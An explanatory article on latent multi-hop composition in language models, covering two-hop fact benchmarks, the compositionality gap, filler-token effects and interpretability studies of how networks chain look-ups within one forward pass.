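# Latent multi-hop composition: how neural networks combine facts learned separately

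## What it means to combine facts without writing the steps

Latent multi-hop composition is a language model's ability to combine facts it learned separately and give the result without writing out the intermediate steps. A typical test, from the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), is to ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model can write that Swift was born in 1989 and that Camilo José Cela won the 1989 prize, or it can reply with only "Camilo José Cela". The short reply doesn't show how the model reached the answer, and researchers have tried to find out when models can answer this way, by what mechanism, and after what kind of training.

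Answering the question requires two facts, each of which can be written as a fact triple of subject, relation and object: (Taylor Swift, year of birth, 1989) and (1989, Nobel laureate in Literature, Camilo José Cela). Looking up one fact is called a hop, so this is a two-hop question. The year 1989 is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, but it does not appear in the question. Researchers call this unnamed middle term the bridge entity, even when it is a year rather than a person or a place.

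Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat each relation as a function. If $r_0$ takes a person to a year of birth and $r_1$ takes a year to its laureate, the question asks for

$$e_2 = r_1(r_0(e_0)),$$

where $e_0$ is Swift, $e_1 = r_0(e_0)$ is the bridge entity and $e_2$ is the answer. A question with $k$ hops chains $k$ functions and has $k-1$ bridge entities.

The nesting matters because $r_1$ cannot be applied until $r_0$ has returned 1989. Other questions need two facts, but not in sequence. For example, a network can retrieve the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died in parallel, then add them. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested both kinds of question and found that models were rather better at the sums, although Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the nested two-hop questions correctly.

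A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps a model writes out before its answer. Wei and colleagues (2022), who gave the term its usual definition in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, noted that the steps let a model use more computation on problems that need it. In latent composition, the model combines stored facts internally, without writing any steps. Experimenters have to prevent it from writing them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, instruct the model to give only the answer, with no text before or after it. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the opening of its reply and marked as wrong any response returned with reasoning. Greenblatt acknowledges a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

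Even then, a correct answer does not prove composition. A web page about 1989 might mention both Swift's birth and Cela's prize, and a model could have memorised the pairing. This is an example of co-occurrence, which means that two facts, or a question's subject and its answer, appear in the same training document. Evans admits that often nobody can be certain whether a model reasoned or remembered, but thinks the Swift answer is probably not memorised.

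### The parts of the network that matter

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models discussed here are transformers, which are stacks of layers (32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B, which many of the experiments use). Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to these numbers and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's hidden state to make its prediction. One run through all the layers, from input to next token, is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, a model makes a new pass for each token, with everything written so far as part of the input.

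Attention and feed-forward layers do the adding. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, while feed-forward layers, which many papers call MLPs, work on one token at a time. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealised example using the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries the information "Michael" forward to the token "Jordan". A feed-forward layer there merges the two names into a single feature for the basketball player, and this feature triggers the associations with him stored in the weights, such as basketball and the Chicago Bulls. Attention then carries the result to the last token, and the model predicts "basketball", although the prompt doesn't contain the name of the sport.

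The look-up in the middle of that sequence is the reason for describing feed-forward layers as a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that their arithmetic is almost that of a store of keys and values. For a hidden state $x$, the layer computes

$$\sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i .$$

Each key $k_i$ responds to some pattern in the text, $f$ turns the strength of the match into a coefficient, and the layer adds the value $v_i$ multiplied by that coefficient. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from this description in *MLPs are Hebbians*. They inserted a fact-storing feed-forward layer into a small transformer and found that storing the facts was not enough for the transformer to use them reliably. Attention produces imperfect keys, so a layer that favours the right answer by only a small margin returns the fact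 when given a clean key but often fails inside the transformer. This problem is probably worse on a second hop, where the network has to compute the key itself instead of getting it from a name in the prompt.

Feed-forward layers are the main store of facts, though not the only one. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) switched off each kind of component over a span of layers and measured how much more this affected factual words than grammatical ones. The gap was 9.9 for feed-forward layers and 7.1 for attention. Facts are also spread across layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) tested this in two open models by patching, which means replacing an internal state of the network with one from another run to see its effect. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", it swapped in states from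 the same prompt about Bill Gates, at one set of layers after another, and checked whether the model still said "German". For most facts the model needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and at least one other set of layers could serve the same purpose.

Because the layers run in order, a network answering a two-hop question must find the bridge entity before it reaches the layer that stores the second fact. A one-hop question has no such constraint. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a network that finds the bridge entity only at layer 20 but stores the second fact at layer 10, which the pass has already gone through. Storing the same fact at several layers reduces the problem, and Liu and colleagues dispute that networks work hop by hop at all.

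A model's weights, the numbers that determine what each component does, change only during training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text and picks up most of its facts. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of documents. Experimenters rely on fine-tuning to teach synthetic facts, which are invented so that they were not in the model's earlier training data. For instance, Balesni and colleagues taught models that someone called Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing.

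### Three places where facts can meet

Suppose a model has learned from one document that Ana is married to Bo and from another that Bo was born in Lima. The model can combine the two facts in written text, in a forward pass, or in its weights during training.

Combining facts is easier when the model writes out the steps. Once it has written "Ana's spouse is Bo", the name Bo is part of the input to every later pass, so the second look-up can start again from the first layer, regardless of which layer holds which fact.

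During a forward pass, the network represents the bridge entity only in its hidden states. Its weights don't need to encode the fact that Ana's spouse comes from Lima, because the network derives it when a question requires it.

The remaining possibility is that training itself leaves the conclusion in the weights, so that the question takes a single look-up. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found signs of this in a study of simple relations. They added new symbols to a model's vocabulary, trained only the numbers that represent those symbols on statements such as a < b and b < c, and then asked about a and c. An earlier version of the work, *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning* (2025), reports that accuracy on the ordering task rose with the distance between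 the two symbols. A model that chained one inequality to the next when asked should do worse on distant pairs, because they need more steps. The rise is what one would expect if training had spread the symbols along something like a number line, where those far apart are easiest to distinguish. The effect was modest. Even with extra training examples, Llama 3 8B averaged 65% over all the relations, against a baseline of 49%. With only the minimum of statements needed for the inference, the result was inconclusive.

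Where a model combines facts matters in practice. If someone later corrects Bo's birthplace in the model, an answer composed in the forward pass should change with it, but a conclusion already stored in the weights may not. Research on latent composition studies how facts are combined in the weights and in the forward pass. It uses written reasoning mainly as a comparison, because a model that answers correctly only when it writes out the steps evidently has the facts.

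### Out-of-context reasoning

The wider name for this field is out-of-context reasoning. Evans uses the term whenever a model reaches a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context, which is the text in front of the model when it answers. Deductive out-of-context reasoning joins stated facts, as in the Swift question. In the inductive form, as Treutlein, Choi and colleagues define it in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), the model infers a hidden value $z$ that no training document states from many indirect observations of it, then uses $z$ in other tasks. For example, a model that learned only the distances from an unnamed city to other cities identified the city as Paris. They think the inference probably happens during fine-tuning. The same kind of documents helped the model less when they were placed in the prompt, with no room for written steps,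 so it is unlikely that the model recalls its training examples and works out $z$ within one pass.

The term first appeared in 2023, in a workshop paper by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*. A fuller study followed. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) used some documents that defined a random string as an alias for a famous person, say "xyz" for Cleopatra, and separate documents that asked and answered questions about xyz. Consistent definitions helped the model answer new questions about the alias, even though no prompt contained both the definition and the questions, so the model had linked the separate documents.

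*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gave the first definition of out-of-context reasoning. A model reasons out of context when a training document influences its reply to a prompt, and the connection between the two takes real understanding to see. The fine-tuning documents stated that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and that Pangolin answers in German. The test prompt asked how Latent AI's assistant would respond to a question about the weather. The correct response was in German, though the prompt named neither the language nor the chatbot. Models failed under ordinary fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description added, they succeeded when the prompt named the chatbot and had partial success when it named only the company, which is the two-hop version.

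Researchers have used the term loosely ever since. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) explains it as the recall of training facts that are absent from the prompt, which need not involve any reasoning. Evans includes arithmetic done without intermediate steps, even though the whole problem is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues themselves conceded that nearly all reasoning by language models qualifies to some degree. For the composition of learned facts, it is more useful to limit the term to cases where the model reaches a conclusion from its training data and neither the premises nor the reasoning steps are in the prompt.

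A failure to compose facts can look like the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A is B" in training generally cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-3, after fine-tuning on descriptions of invented celebrities in one word order, scored close to 0% in the other. The usual explanation is that a model trained to predict each token from the ones before it practices going from A to B but not from B to A. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, still measured reverse accuracy near 0% after standard next-token training. So a model taught "Hay is the spouse of Russ" and then asked where Russ's spouse was born would probably fail at the first hop, before it had any facts to combine. To avoid this, experimenters need to teach each fact in the direction the question will use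 and test each hop separately.

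## Scores on two-hop questions about real-world facts

The most direct test of composition is to ask a model two-hop questions about the real world and count its right answers. The count alone is hard to interpret, because a model that gets a question wrong may simply not know one of the two facts. Press and colleagues (2022) therefore asked for each fact separately as well. They measured the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong among those whose single facts it answers correctly:

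$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(\text{both single hops right, two-hop answer wrong})}{N(\text{both single hops right})}$$

Suppose a model has answered 100 two-hop questions, along with the two single-hop questions behind each of them, with these invented results:

| First hop | Second hop | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 24 | 36 |
| right | wrong | 3 | 17 |
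| wrong | right | 2 | 10 |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | 7 |

The model knows both facts for 60 of the 100 two-hop questions but fails to combine them in 36 of those, so the gap is 36/60, or 60%. It answers 30 of the 100 questions correctly, so its overall accuracy is 30%.

Definitions of the gap vary a little. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the proportion of examples in which the model gets both hops right and the composition wrong. Taken literally, that is 36 out of all 100 questions. This number shrinks when a model knows fewer facts, because there are fewer pairs to fail on. Dividing by the 60 questions for which the model knows both facts avoids that, but it can hide progress. If a later model knew both facts for 90 questions and combined them correctly in 36, up from 24, its gap would still be 60%.

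In the lower three rows, the model missed at least one of the single facts but still got 6 of the 40 two-hop questions (15%) right, probably without composing the facts. If it also got 15% of the top row right without composition, that would account for 9 of the 24 apparent successes there. The real number could be higher, because a model that knows two facts about someone was probably trained on more text about that person. It could also be lower, if in some of the six cases the model knew the fact but got the single-hop question wrong because of its wording.

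Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and the models consistently failed to combine facts that they could recall one at a time. GPT-3 came out in 2020, but *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found the same gap in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two later families of open models, on a wider range of tasks. In one task, the model must name the capital of the country where a park is located, and in another, the year a book's author was born. Some of the tasks need no facts about the world, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Balesni and colleagues found that, on an existing set of real-world questions, frontier models did better when they wrote out their reasoning than when they answered immediately, although the difference may be getting smaller as models grow.

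### False successes and false failures

Balesni and colleagues use the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The answer is Yoko Ono, and the bridge entity is John Lennon. Articles about the song are likely to mention Ono, and a model that has read enough of them can link "Imagine", "spouse" and "Yoko Ono" without recalling who performed the song. This is hard to avoid with real-world facts because people write about related things together.

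Co-occurrence strongly affects recall even of single facts. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained twelve small models on English Wikipedia after labelling every passage with the people, places and things it mentions, so they could count how often a question's subject and answer had appeared in the same passage. Their models answered 7.4% of the questions in a standard test of factual recall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Other open models of similar size showed the same pattern. This sensitivity to co-occurrence means that a model can answer a two-hop question without combining two facts. If "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" appear together often enough, the model can store the pair like any other fact.

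A model can also score by guessing. If a test asks for the native language of various authors and most of them wrote in English, a model that always replies "English" will do well. Or it can answer from part of the question. A model asked who founded the company that makes the Ford Focus could produce "Henry Ford" from the car's name, without identifying the company. Tests that use a few common relations and famous subjects are especially prone to both problems.

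Balesni and colleagues, relying on earlier work by Yang and colleagues, think memorised answers can explain most of the measured accuracy, but not all of it. They add that it is notoriously hard to filter documents across a whole pretraining corpus, which prevents strong conclusions about memorisation.

Tests can also underestimate a model's ability, though this gets less attention. The scoring may be too strict, since exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in an unexpected form. The prompt may not bring out what the model can do, and this can have a large effect, as the filler-token results below show. The experiment may also be unlike anything in the model's normal training. Balesni and colleagues found that models taught two invented facts in separate documents could combine them no better than chance, but they warn against concluding that models can't compose facts at all.

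### A test set without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a test set, SOCRATES (short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning"), to remove the false successes. They left out every question whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. They also chose the relations and facts carefully, and removed cases where a model might guess the answer or get it from a partial match. A correct answer to one of the remaining questions is better evidence of composition than a correct answer about "Imagine".

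Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without writing out the steps, counting only questions whose single facts it knows. It is roughly the complement of the compositionality gap. Scores varied widely with the type of bridge entity. The best models reached 80% when the bridge was a country but only 5% when it was a year, equivalent to compositionality gaps of roughly 20% and 95%.

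This makes any overall score on two-hop questions hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions. Such a model would score 42.5% on a test with equal numbers of country and year bridges, but 72.5% on a test with nine country bridges for every year bridge. Researchers have disagreed about whether models can compose facts, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the failures in earlier studies as unstable across domains and settings. Some of that instability may come from differences in the mix of questions.

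The reason countries are so much easier is less clear. One possible reason is that writers frequently state facts about countries (their capitals, currencies, presidents), while a year more often appears at the end of a fact, as the date when something happened. A model would then have had much more training in starting a look-up from "France" than from "1989". Another is that some shortcuts got through the filter, and more of them involve countries.

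The filter makes mistakes because it finds co-occurrence by searching text for names, and names vary. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that an article may call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or just "the team". A search for the full name misses those passages, but adding the shorter names brings in passages about the city of Buffalo. In their comparison, a search based on labelled entities did better than string search for 66% to 80% of entities, depending on the method. Its precision stayed above 97%, while that of string search fell as low as 27%. False matches cause the filter to throw out good questions. Missed passages leave contaminated questions in the test, which inflates the score, so the 80% score is probably a little high.

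### Chains of unrelated facts

Greenblatt joined facts so unrelated that hardly anyone would have written about them together, instead of searching for documents that contain both ends of a question. One of his questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that rubidium is element 37, add 1900, and recall the 1937 laureate.

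Every chain starts from a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, the number of seats a US state has in Congress or in its own lower house, or the answer to a trivia question. A template then turns that number, n, into the element with atomic number n, the nth state to join the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + n. The awards are Miss America, the acting Oscars and four of the Nobel Prizes, and for the Nobels he used only years with a single winner. Other templates lead from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, and from an award winner to a year or day of birth. Some of these results are also numbers, so the chain can continue to three or four hops. No chain uses the same type of template twice, which prevents questions like "What element has the atomic number of oxygen?"

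Greenblatt also designed the templates so that guessing would rarely work. Each one has many possible answers, and a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values. As a check, he points to the very low score of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model that should be decent at guessing. He also avoided descriptions that are almost names. For example, Andrew Johnson is so often introduced as "the 17th US president" that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than two.

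These were the best results for three of the models:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. GPT-4's 3.9% on three hops is also no better than guessing.

Not knowing the individual facts can't explain much of the failure, at least for Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the chains when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse on the chains than the older Opus 4. If Gemini 3 Pro knows the individual facts about as well as Opus 4.5, its compositionality gap on two-hop questions is close to 40%.

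The drop from two hops to three is roughly what we would expect if each additional link succeeded or failed independently. Squaring Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score of 60% gives 36%, close to the 34% that Greenblatt measured for three hops. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives just under 10%, and the measured score was 7%. At four hops, the calculation predicts about 22% for Gemini, but its actual score was lower. Perhaps the network runs out of layers after three look-ups, though the four-hop questions also use a different mix of templates, so the comparison is loose.

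The 60% is more impressive than it looks next to the SOCRATES results, because most of Greenblatt's two-hop chains have a number as their bridge. Many convert that number into a year, and earlier models failed on year bridges. Many also include an addition that doesn't count as a hop.

The scores still depend on which facts the chains use. Greenblatt made an easier version from facts he expected to be more familiar, keeping only the templates for elements and for states joining the union. Changing only the facts raised Opus 4's score from 31% to 52% and lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 53%, which cut the difference between them from 29 percentage points to one. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini is unusually good at recalling award winners, who don't appear in the easier version.

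Greenblatt estimates a little under a 10% chance that unreported reasoning greatly inflated Gemini 3 Pro's results. He limited each reply to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning, and a much higher limit made no substantial difference. Hidden reasoning should also have helped Gemini do well on four-hop questions, but it didn't do well on them. The unusual set-up may also have lowered its score.

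### Filler tokens and repeated questions

The figures for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 in the table come from prompts with filler tokens, which are extra text with no useful content. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. On two-hop questions, the filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% and Opus 4's from 17% to 31%. On three-hop questions, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 18% to 34% and Opus 4's from 5% to 7%.

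Putting a count to 300 in the prompt can help a model recall facts such as who won a Nobel Prize. The model doesn't write these numbers itself, so it can't use them to store notes. Each number gives the network another hidden state to compute before it has to answer, and attention can carry the results forward. The extra tokens don't add layers, so the longest possible sequence of steps stays the same. Filler could help by giving the network more parallel attempts at a look-up, but that is a guess. Greenblatt still counts the result as an answer from a single forward pass, since the model reads the question and the filler together and writes nothing before the answer.

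Repeating the question works about as well. Repetition also helps when a model has to add numerical facts rather than chain facts together. With no worked examples, Opus 4.5 got 64.7% of these sums right when the prompt contained the question once and 84.7% when it contained the question five times. Greenblatt says he doesn't know why repetition can substitute for examples.

Filler still affects a 2026 model's accuracy, sometimes for the worse. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* tested filler on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, again without written reasoning. With 500 counting tokens, accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten counting tokens lowered accuracy by 14 points.

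So a score without filler or repetition is better read as a lower bound on what the model can do. This matters for comparisons over time, because earlier studies generally asked each question once and took the first answer. It also matters in ordinary use, where other text nearly always surrounds a question. Greenblatt chose the filler results as his headline figures because models will typically have tokens somewhere that they can use for reasoning nobody sees.

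### Gao's prediction and the models of 2026

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to compose facts without a chain of thought. He set up two questions on the prediction market site Manifold to test this. The first was whether a model could add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death by 2026. The second was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

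Greenblatt asked models from late 2025 both questions. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the sum right in all 128 attempts. The second question is harder because the model has to use the sum for another look-up. Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed every time. A famous question might have leaked into the training data, so Greenblatt also wrote large sets of similar ones. On the new sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. On the new questions whose answer is the name of an element, they scored 7.3% and 36.0%.

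He concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes. This seems right for the sums. The harder question is less clear, since only one of the models could answer it, and only with filler or a good deal of luck. Rohan Subramani noted in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026) that one of the markets was still open and stood at 68%.

Greenblatt's figures cover models released up to the end of 2025, and progress since then appears to have been fast. Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. He told both models to answer with their first token, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. He estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, including some that need fairly rare facts, and that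 Sol can manage two or three.

His most useful prompts form a series. All of them ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname, where the inventor is the one who gave his name to the airport of a certain capital city. They differ only in how they describe the city:

| Description of the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
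| the national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the one farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the one farthest down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The final answer is the same in every row, and the model can clearly recall the last part of the chain. Accuracy falls as each row adds a link to the beginning. The drop from 70% to 62% could easily be chance, with 50 attempts at each, but the drop from 62% to 20% is too large for that, and it comes from adding a fact as well known as Einstein's birthplace. If the model had memorised the answer or was guessing it, there would be no obvious reason for accuracy to fall steadily as the description of the city got longer.

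The study is small and informal, as Subramani says. Repeating one question 50 times gives a precise score for that question but little information about how the model would do on others. He thinks Astra may sometimes reach an answer without taking every step, though he considers this unlikely for most of the prompts. He also suspects that much of the improvement comes from Astra's architecture, because it is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once in a forward pass.

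*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that Astra correctly answered all 1,000 questions on a task called n-hop lookup, with chains of up to ten hops, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. Astra's score may not measure the ability to compose stored facts at all, because the post doesn't explain whether the model had to recall the facts or could find them in the prompt, which is much easier. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it needed, and repeated them, it correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of those with four hops. He describes this as simple string matching, which needs no knowledge.

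### What undisclosed training data conceal

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their training data, so nobody outside these companies can check whether a question's subject and answer appeared together in it. Every claim that a model composed the facts therefore depends on how unlikely it is that the subject and answer appeared together. For a single question built on a chain like Greenblatt's, this is quite unlikely. It's harder to rule out that a company trained its model on many questions of this kind. Greenblatt kept his dataset out of the public code and asked others not to post it. Subramani wrote his own questions partly because he suspected that Astra had trained on the problems in another test, though he no longer strongly suspects this.

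Even if every question were new, scores could still depend on whether the pretraining data had combined facts about the same individuals. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained models on fully controlled text that combined facts about only some of the individuals it described. The models recalled single facts with 97% accuracy but failed to compose them. Adding compositional examples to the pretraining data helped with new questions about the individuals in those examples, but never with questions about anyone else.

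If commercial models behave in the same way, their scores on real-world questions depend on which people and things the questions are about. Many quizzes, lists and articles combine facts about Nobel laureates, chemical elements and US states, but not about a private person who appears in two documents. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% could come from a model that has a 60% chance of combining any two facts it knows, or from one that nearly always succeeds with entities whose facts were combined in its training data and nearly always fails with the rest. A test built from famous facts can't distinguish these two models, even though they would perform very differently on questions about someone obscure.

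## How a network looks up two facts in one pass

Researchers looking inside the network have found that, on many questions, it does the two look-ups one after the other. Early layers identify the entity a description refers to, attention carries the result to the end of the question, and later layers retrieve the answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced this sequence in six open models with 32 to 80 layers. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to generate 82,020 questions written as unfinished sentences, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They discarded any that a model could complete from only part of the question. For example, they dropped the Imagine question if the model still produced "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is".

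The most important words in the sentence are "Imagine" and "is". The network can't identify John Lennon until "Imagine" completes the description, and it must have the answer by the last word, "is".

Biran and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes, which reads a hidden state by patching it into a second prompt. This prompt listed names with short descriptions (Syria is a country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio is an American actor) and ended with the placeholder "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the state from "Imagine" at a given layer and let the model continue the text. If the continuation was about John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present at that layer. When models answered the two-hop question correctly, the method recovered the bridge entity from the end of the description in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model.

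For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, each stage first appeared at these layers on average:

| Stage | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable at the end of the description | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information from there reaches the last word | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Correct answer readable at the last word | 13.5 | 17.2 |

For the middle row, the researchers used two tests. They blocked the last word's attention to the end of the description, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model's answer changed. They also looked for the bridge entity in the last word's states. Across the six models, at least one test detected a transfer for 78% to 97% of the correct answers.

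The layer numbers are approximate because a patched state passes through more layers in the second run before the model produces any output, and those layers may finish a look-up that the original run had only begun. A success at layer 9 therefore shows only that the network could get Lennon from the state, and it may not have done so by that layer in the original run. This may be why Patchscopes also recovered the correct answer from the last word in 40% of the questions that Llama 3 8B got wrong.

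### When the bridge comes too late

If the bridge entity emerges after the only layers that store the second fact, the model can't use it to look that fact up. This may explain the wrong answers in the table, which come from questions where Llama 3 8B knew both facts. On these questions, its bridge entity emerged three layers later than on the questions it got right. Four of the six models showed a delay, though one delay was tiny, and in the other two the bridge entity emerged slightly earlier on wrong answers. When Llama 3 8B answered wrongly, information also reached the last word at layer 7.5, before the bridge entity was readable, so attention may have copied the state too soon. But for wrong answers, Biran and colleagues counted any change in the model's text as a sign of transfer. This looser test would tend to detect transfer earlier, which weakens the comparison with correct answers.

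The researchers then tested this explanation with a method called back-patching. They took a question that the model had answered wrongly and recorded a hidden state at a later layer. Then they ran the question again, inserted that state at the same word in an earlier layer, and let the pass continue. A state that already contained the bridge entity could now go through the fact-storing layers a second time. Depending on the model and the word, 32% to 66% of the wrong answers became right for at least one choice of layers.

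That condition matters because a 32-layer model has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer. With so many attempts, some successes may be luck. Nobody knows in advance which pair will work, and Biran and colleagues say the method isn't practical and that writing out the steps would be far more effective. Still, back-patching gave the network no new facts, because the inserted state came from the same question and the weights didn't change. The result supports the idea that many failures come from a lack of layers, which a looped transformer addresses by repeating its layers in every pass.

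The order of the look-ups is less clear in longer chains. Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to two open models, using real-world questions with two to four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge entity again came first. In Llama 3 8B, it was readable at the question's subject from layer 4.6 on average, and the answer was readable at the last word from layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, however, the final answer was readable at the last word from layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject at layer 5.6, which could not happen if the network worked strictly hop by hop.

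Liu and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward layers recall many possibly relevant facts at once, and that attention in deeper layers selects among them. Readings from early layers are noisy, but the answer still appeared before the bridge entity after the team filtered out doubtful readings. This order could also come from a memorised link between the question's subject and its answer. The team accepts this, and regards such early recall as a cause of the shortcuts that other studies try to remove.

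### How common the pathway is

Finding Lennon in the hidden state at "Imagine" doesn't prove that the network worked out who performed the song, because it might retrieve Lennon whenever it reads the title, whatever the question asks. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had already devised a test that can distinguish the two possibilities. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, including "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

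They read the hidden states with the logit lens, which treats an intermediate state as if it were the network's output. For the state $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, it computes

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm rescales the state, the matrix $W_U$ turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The network normally does this only after its last layer. Yang and colleagues did it to the state at the end of the description in each layer, and used the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder" to measure how strongly the network recalled him.

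To test the first hop, the researchers changed the description "the singer of 'Superstition'" so that it no longer referred to Wonder. They changed either the song, as in "the singer of 'Thriller'", or the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". Changing the relation keeps the title, so a network that merely associated the title with Wonder should recall him about as strongly as before. In LLaMA-2 70B, at the best layer, recall was stronger with the original description in 78% of cases when they changed the song and 76% when they changed the relation, compared with 50% expected by chance. The network evidently takes the relation into account.

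For the second hop, they adjusted the hidden state slightly in the direction that made Wonder's name more probable. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 61% to 65% of cases at the best layer, where chance would again give 50%. The adjustment tests cause and effect, but only for a tiny change at one layer, and it doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly.

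Only the first hop improved with model size. Yang and colleagues thought this might explain why the compositionality gap hadn't shrunk in larger GPT-3 models. The gap did shrink in the later Llama 3 family, where *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* measured a fall from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, on a sample of four tasks.

Both tests succeeded on about 40% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance. This average is weak evidence that the two hops work together. In LLaMA-2 7B, for instance, the first test succeeded on 71% of prompts and the second on 64%. If the results were unrelated, both tests would succeed on about 45% of prompts, and they did on 46%.

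Some types of question gave much stronger results. Yang and colleagues set a threshold of 64% (80% of 80%) for success on both tests, and at most 12 of the 52 types (23%) passed it. The type that asks for the national anthem of a country described but not named in the prompt passed in every model, whichever part of the description the researchers changed. Its bridge entity is a country, the kind of bridge that models also handled best in SOCRATES. Yang and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound because they examined one pathway at one layer at a time, and the network may have other pathways.

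### Stepwise and direct answers

A model can also answer a two-hop question without any visible bridge entity. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* used the logit lens on tasks that combine two functions, mainly in Llama 3 3B. Each prompt gave ten worked examples but didn't name the relations. In one task, the examples paired English words with the Spanish for their opposites, such as "bogus" with "auténtico". The English opposite, "authentic", became readable in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. In another task, the model had to give the birth year of a film's director. The director's name never became readable, even when the model got the year right.

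In 82% of examples, the intermediate term was either strongly readable or almost absent. The network was not much more accurate on tasks where the term was readable ($r^2 = 0.22$), so it can answer correctly either way.

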